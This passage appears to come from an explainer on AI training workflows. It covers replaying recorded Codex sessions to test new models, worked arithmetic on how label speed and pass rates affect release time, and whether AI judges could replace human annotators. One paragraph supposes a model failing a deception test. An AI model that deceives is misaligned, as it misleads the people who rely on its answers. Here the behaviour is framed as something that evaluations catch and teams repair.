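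OpenAI has since made more use of past work in this way. According to 日本時事新聞, in one test it recreates recorded Codex sessions to see how a new model tends to behave in them. This can save some of the time employees spend trying out each model, but only for situations similar to the recorded ones.

Better labels might save more time than faster ones by producing models less likely to fail their final tests. In the earlier invented example, a round in which labeling overlapped with engineering took 7.5 weeks. If 80% of models pass and each failure requires another full round, the average release takes 7.5/0.8, or about 9.4 weeks. Instant labels would reduce that to 8.75 weeks. If more careful human labels raised the pass rate to 90% without lengthening the round, the average would fall to 8.3 weeks.

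Fast labels could still help a team fix a model that fails an evaluation. If the model fails a test for deception, the team may want new comparisons of its honest and dishonest responses, and a three-week wait for annotators could delay the release. An AI judge would remove that wait if it could reliably recognize the deception, which is harder than choosing the better of two summaries.

A long evaluation can also keep human labeling from delaying the next round, because annotators can compare the new model's answers while testers and managers are still deciding whether to release it. If both take two weeks, the next round can start with fresh labels as soon as managers decide. If they reject the model, the team can use the same labels to help repair it.
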